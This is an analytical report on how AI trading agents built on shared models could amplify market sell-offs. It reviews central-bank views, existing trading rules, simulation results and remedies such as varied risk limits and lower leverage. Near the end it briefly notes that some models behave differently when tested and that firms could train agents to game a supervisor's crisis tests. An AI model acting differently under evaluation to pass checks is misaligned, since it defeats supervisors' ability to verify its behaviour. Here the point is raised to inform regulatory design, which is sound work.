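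Breeden mentioned two remedies that the Bank could explore in simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, but she did not propose a diversity requirement. One remedy is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. The other is a kind of circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The drawback of a kill switch is that it also stops the agents that are buying. In Ross and colleagues' market, for example, language models with sound information pushed the price back towards the asset's true value.

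Hall gave another speech, "Principals and Agents", in November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall, who had earlier raised worries about collusion and volatility, now also saw a threat to liquidity provision. If agents took over market making, they might all pull back at once, as some market makers seem to have done in August 2007.

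Later that month the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In the Bank's October survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, though these figures cover all uses, not just trading. The committee also noted that harm could occur even if every agent worked as intended, so a rule against faulty agents would not be enough.

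Brunnermeier (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calling for segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. A separate market for human traders could keep working if the agents' market failed, but sales would move prices more in the smaller markets. If trading in a stock split evenly between two markets, a given sale would be twice as large relative to its market's volume, and its price impact would be 41% larger under the square-root rule. Anyone who traded in both markets would also carry price falls from one to the other.

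### Which existing rules reach trading agents

Under MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that places its own orders fits this definition. Firms covered by the law must test their systems, set trading limits and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In the United States, brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes, whether a person or a program sends them.

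These rules require each firm to control its own systems, but none requires firms to use different models. Five funds could comply while their agents ran on the same model, held the same stocks and sold when volatility reached the same level. Asking a chatbot what to sell and then typing in the order falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading.

The EU's law on digital resilience comes closest to a diversity rule. Before financial firms sign a contract for an important technology service, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one supplier. But they do not have to use a second supplier, and the law is mainly about outages and cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. The areas they cover that Business Quarter lists, such as management oversight, testing and incident management, also concern how a firm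 runs its own systems.

One existing rule does apply to the whole market. American exchanges halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Kohli considers such circuit breakers necessary but points out that they take effect late. They would not have halted trading on 7 and 8 August 2007, when quantitative funds lost heavily even though the index rose.

### What a requirement could say

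"Diversity" is too vague for a rule, so the table gives precise versions of eight possible requirements. The numbers are only illustrations, although Kohli tested the limit on trading during market stress.

| Requirement | Possible wording | What it would act on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on reliance on one provider | One provider's models may decide trades for at most 40% of a firm's agent-managed money | a faulty update or outage at that provider |
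| Second model family | A model that another developer trained must approve any sale above $10 million | errors that only one family makes |
| Disclosure of model origin | Each order carries a record of the base model, version and research models behind it | supervisors' lack of data |
| Varied instructions or training | At most a fifth of a platform's clients may have agents with the same instructions | identical readings of the same news |
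| Varied risk thresholds | A platform spreads its clients' volatility limits evenly between 16% and 24% | sales that start at the same moment |
| Slower execution | An agent takes at least five days to carry out a large cut in shareholdings | the size of each day's sales |
| Limit on trading in stress | Once agents' combined orders pass 20% of normal daily volume, a cap holds them to 10% | the size of the agents' combined sales |
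| Lower leverage | A fund's positions may total at most three times its capital | forced sales after a loss |

Firms can satisfy the first two requirements in a way that makes them more alike. For example, suppose two markets use the same two models. In the first market, half the funds use one model and half use the other. In the second, every fund splits its money evenly between both. The models have equal shares in both markets, so provider concentration is 0.5 in each.

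In the earlier example with a common variance of 30, a family variance of 30 and an individual variance of 40, two funds in the first market have a correlation of 0.6 if they use the same model and 0.3 if they do not, or 0.45 on average. In the second market, each fund averages out some of the family error, which cuts its family variance to 15 and its total variance to 85. Any two funds share 45 of that, so their correlation is 0.53. Each fund is better protected against one model's mistakes, but its losses are more likely to coincide with those of every other fund.

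A rule against crowding would therefore have to limit a model's share of the whole market. Such a rule is harder to write because somebody has to decide which funds may use the popular model.

### Mixing roles, models and randomness

Begin and colleagues tested three ways to make the agents in their ten-agent prediction markets err on different questions. They gave the agents distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.2 to 1.8. They also compared copies of one model with different models.

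| Method | Error correlation | Effective number out of ten | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical agents | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% ± 5.9 |
| Varied temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% ± 3.5 |
| Varied roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% ± 5.2 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | not reported |

Giving agents different roles caused no measurable loss of accuracy and doesn't require a second model supplier. The accuracy figures overlap, so the roles may not have improved the markets, and the loss from varying the agents' temperatures is also uncertain.

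The last row overstates the benefit of mixing models, because its effective number of 2.2 assumes that all ten agents use different models. If five agents instead use Llama and five use Qwen, the combination that Begin and colleagues suggest, 20 of the 45 pairs of agents still share a model. With the measured correlations of about 0.6 for those pairs and 0.40 for the others, the average correlation is 0.49 and the effective number is about 1.9. Mixing two model families may therefore reduce correlation no more than varying the agents' roles does, though the figures come from separate experiments.

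Low correlation is not valuable in itself, as the effect of adding randomness shows most clearly. When all agents used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.3, their correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while their accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.3%. At 1.5, correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%. Agents that decided by independent coin tosses would be uncorrelated but no more accurate than chance. Random errors cancel out in the market's total orders, but each fund would have to accept worse decisions for the sake of the others.

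Roles have a different limitation, which is that ten rival funds might each independently decide to make their agent a careful sceptic. In the experiment, one team made sure that all ten roles were different. And in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets, even different mandates did not lead agents with the same model to take opposite sides.

Begin and colleagues propose that prediction-market platforms monitor the effective number of agents and consider requiring traders to disclose where their models come from. Disclosure alone does not change any trades, but other requirements would be hard to enforce without it.

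### Changing how agents sell

Kohli tested remedies in the simulation of AI advisers, with agents managing 5% of the market. Each test reran the simulation with the same market history, clients and views, changing only the remedy. The first column of results shows the effect on the simulation's main measure of bad weeks, which is the agent-caused fall exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. The second shows the effect on clients, measured as the change in the guaranteed yearly return they would find as attractive as their uncertain one.

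| Remedy | Change in the bad-week figure | Effect on clients, basis points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +3 ± 22 |
| More personal views (80% instead of 40%) | +6% ± 3 | +41 ± 13 |
| Random noise in each agent's views, largest amount | +12% ± 4 | −226 ± 26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +40 ± 13 |
| Varied risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −2 ± 28 |
| Cap on agents' trading in stress | −35% ± 4 | 0 ± 21 |
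| Slower trades, varied rules and the cap together | −63% ± 4 | +36 ± 34 |
| The same, with ten providers and more personal views | −62% ± 8 | +49 ± 111 |

Ten equal providers made no measurable difference on their own and did not improve the combined remedy. Noise was harmful because agents kept trading on it. They replaced their whole portfolio about eleven times a year instead of once, and their clients paid for every trade.

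The three successful remedies overlap. If they worked independently, together they would leave 0.76 × 0.48 × 0.65, or 24%, of the fall. That would be a reduction of 76%, but the observed reduction was 63%. Slower trades and varied rules would give 64% without the cap, so the cap probably adds little when the other two are in place. It took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone but on only 0.7% of days in the combination. A much tighter cap cut the bad-week figure by 59% on its own, but it was active on more than half of all days, so it was in effect a limit on ordinary trading.

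Varying the agents' volatility limits spreads their sales over time. Suppose volatility climbs steadily from 15% to 25% over ten days, and each agent keeps only as many shares as its limit allows. If every agent has a limit of 20%, none of them sells in the first five days, and all of them sell 20% of their shares in the next five. If five equal groups have limits of 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%, the agents together sell 6% of their shares in the first five days and 14% in the next five. The total is 20% in both cases, but varied limits reduce the amount sold in the heaviest five days.

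This does not help if volatility jumps from 15% to 25% overnight, because both sets of agents then sell 20% at once. Kohli therefore also varied how quickly the agents' volatility estimates react. In the earlier example, a 5% fall raised the estimate from 16% to about 25%. If the formula gave the latest day a weight of 3% instead of 6%, the estimate would rise only to 21%, and an agent with a limit of 20% would sell 5% of its shares instead of 20%.

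The best remedy depends on the rule that causes the sales. When every agent had a volatility limit and the agents together managed 10% of the market, varying their rules cut the bad-week figure by 65%, while slowing their trades cut it by only 19%. When every agent instead had a rule to sell half its shares after a 15% loss, slowing trades cut the figure by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect.

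Kohli's own theory had suggested the opposite for slower trades. Volatility formulas use squared price moves, so a sale that lowers the price by 4% in one day adds 16 to the sum of squares, while four daily falls of 1% add only 4. Selling slowly should therefore reduce the sales triggered by volatility rules in particular. But in the full simulation, most of the volatility came from the outside market, and selling slowly could not reduce that. Varying the loss limits added little because clients already held different proportions of their portfolios in shares. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% when share prices fall by 17%, while one with 30% in shares loses that much only when prices halve.

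The combined remedy cut the bad-week figure by 59–70% across 14 variations of Kohli's assumptions, including linear price impact and agents with risk rules throughout. It also prevented the collapse that occurred in one run when the impact of orders could triple in volatile markets. In the replay of the 2020 crash, it reduced the extra fall from 858 basis points to 252, though with a margin of 263 either way. Its effect on clients was never distinguishable from zero in these variations.

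These results are probably a best case for the remedies, because the baseline agents share a volatility threshold, which leaves a lot of similarity to remove. The agents also follow fixed formulas and cannot anticipate the cap. A real agent that knew about a cap at 20% of daily volume would have a reason to sell before its rivals used up the allowance. If other traders knew that the agents needed five days to sell, they could sell first and buy back later at a lower price.

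### Why the two sets of tests agree

Begin and colleagues found that using different models makes agents less alike, while Kohli found that using different providers does not make bad weeks milder. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Begin and colleagues used prediction markets to test whether agents give wrong answers to the same questions. Their agents had no risk rules, so none sold automatically. In Kohli's simulation, bad weeks come mainly from risk rules, which a second model does not change and which can make two agents sell on the same day even if they disagree about every company.

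Having several providers still limits the damage from an error in one provider's model. The combined remedy helps when an error reaches every provider's users, and it lowered the resulting fall from 122 basis points to 64.

Kohli recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in single stocks, but the simulation supports this only weakly. For agents with ordinary views, having ten equal providers changed the extreme moves of single stocks relative to the index by −1%, give or take 3 points. More personal views reduced these moves by 10%, and the combination of slower trades, varied rules and the cap reduced them by 24%. So changing how agents sell worked better, even though shared views cause this problem.

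The Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee argue that authorities must prevent risk from shared models because nobody can diversify it away afterwards. Kohli also favors prevention but would focus more on selling rules than on the choice of model.

### Lower leverage

Neither set of tests included borrowed money, although leverage was one of the main causes of the losses in August 2007. Simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose a fund has capital C, its lenders allow a leverage of L, and it has borrowed up to that limit. Its positions total LC. If it loses a fraction r of that amount, its capital falls by rLC, and its lenders now allow positions of only L(C − rLC). The fund must therefore close

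$$LC-L(C-rLC)=L^2\,r\,C.$$

The market-neutral fund from earlier had $100 million and a leverage of six. A 2% loss on its positions forced it to close 6² × 0.02 × $100 million, or $72 million. With a leverage of three, the same price moves would force it to close only $18 million. Even if a second fund of the same size and leverage bought the positions that the first could no longer hold at the lower leverage, the two would have to close $36 million in total, half as much as before.

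Lower leverage works regardless of why the funds' positions are similar, so a supervisor doesn't need to know which model anyone uses. EU law already lets supervisors limit borrowing by hedge funds and similar funds when it threatens financial stability. Funds resist lower leverage because it reduces their returns in good years. A limit also has to cover derivatives, since a fund can use them to make the same bet without borrowing. A leverage limit would change nothing for ordinary clients without debts, like those in Kohli's simulation.

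### Objections and replies

Some funds would have to give up the best model. This is a serious objection to any rule about models, because a market full of worse traders might have worse prices. But a second model does not have to be as good as the first to improve the market's average view. Suppose half of a very large number of agents switch to it. If the first model's typical error is 1, the second's is s and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the average error is

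$$\frac{1+s^2+2\rho s}{4}.$$

The variance with the first model alone is 1. If the correlation is 0.4, the mixture has a lower variance as long as the second model's typical error is less than 38% larger than the first's. If the correlation is 0.7, the limit is 17%. Since more capable models tend to make more similar errors, this argument for diversity could weaken over time. Varied thresholds, slower trades and lower leverage avoid the objection because they let every fund keep its preferred model.

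A fund that switched would bear the cost but share the benefit with the whole market, so it has little reason to switch voluntarily. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms likewise had little reason to give up a shared algorithm that made both worse off. The same problem affects remedies that seem to cost nothing. Kohli found that slower trades saved clients money when every agent slowed down together, but a fund that waits five days while its rivals sell immediately gets the worst price. This is an argument for a rule that binds everyone, or for making funds with crowded positions hold more capital, so that they pay for some of the risk they create.

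A rule may be unnecessary, because funds earn more by finding what others have missed. There is some evidence for this. Hedge funds that advertised AI had less correlated returns than other funds, and several of Fayaz and colleagues' Grok agents avoided stocks because they seemed crowded. But the quantitative funds of 2007 had the same motive and still ended up with similar portfolios, because none could see what the others held. The motive also affects what a fund buys much more than when it sells, since a fund earns no extra profit from having an unusual volatility limit.

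Varying volatility limits also conflicts with the duty to treat clients properly. A limit exists to protect the client, and a platform that gave two identical clients different limits would have to explain why one sold at 16% and the other at 24%. Kohli replies, correctly, that every client would still have a limit, but the client with the higher limit would take more risk for the benefit of the market. A platform could reduce the unfairness by keeping each limit within the range that suits the client and mainly varying how quickly the volatility estimate reacts.

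Finally, a firm can comply with a diversity rule without making its agents behave more differently from one another. It could hire two suppliers whose models give almost the same answers, like the apparently unconnected pair that Kim and colleagues found. The best way to prevent this is to test how agents behave instead of counting how many differently named models they use.

### A hypothetical rule

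Suppose a supervisor introduced an exit test for every firm whose agents manage more than $1 billion. Each quarter, a firm would file

- the base model and version behind each agent, including any models that do its research
- its positions, borrowing and derivatives
- its automatic risk rules, with their thresholds and the speed of the resulting sales
- the amount of each stock that its agents sell in 400 invented crises, averaged over several runs.

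The supervisor would add up the firms' sales for each stock in each crisis. The rule could cap the agents' combined first-day sales of a stock at one normal day's trading volume. For example, suppose three firms own a stock that normally trades $40 million a day. On the first day of one crisis, Firm A's agents sell $30 million, Firm B's sell $24 million and Firm C's sell $6 million. The total is $60 million, so each firm must reduce its sales by a third, to $20 million, $16 million and $4 million.

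The firms could choose how to do this. Firm A might spread its sales over two days, Firm B might give some of its portfolios a different volatility limit, and Firm C might own less of the stock. A firm could also add a second model, but this would count only if the new agents sold less in the test, so the supervisor would not need to decide how different two models have to be.

The supervisor could check the filings by rerunning a random sample of crises on a sealed copy of each agent. After a volatile day, it could also compare each firm's actual orders with its test results. A firm whose agents sold 10% of their shares in the test but 40% in a similar real fall would have to explain the difference.

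Firms could still evade the rule, most easily by having an employee click "approve" on every order and then claiming that people made the decisions. The supervisor could treat orders as the agent's own if employees approve more than, say, 95% of its proposals. A firm could also divide its money among subsidiaries below the $1 billion cutoff, so the rule would have to count all money under common ownership together. It would still miss small, unrelated funds. For example, 200 funds with $500 million each could crowd into the same stocks with a total of $100 billion.

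An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real life, and a firm could encourage this by training its agents to sell less in any scenario that resembles the test's invented crises. Comparing an agent's test results with its real orders would reveal the difference only after a real market fall. Even an honest firm would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated its base model.

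The rule could also create new similarities between agents. If the supervisor published the test crises, all firms would prepare their agents for the same ones. If it announced that a volatility limit of 24% passed the test, many firms would choose 24%, and their agents would again start selling at the same moment. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to keep the crises secret, change them every quarter and avoid recommending any single threshold.
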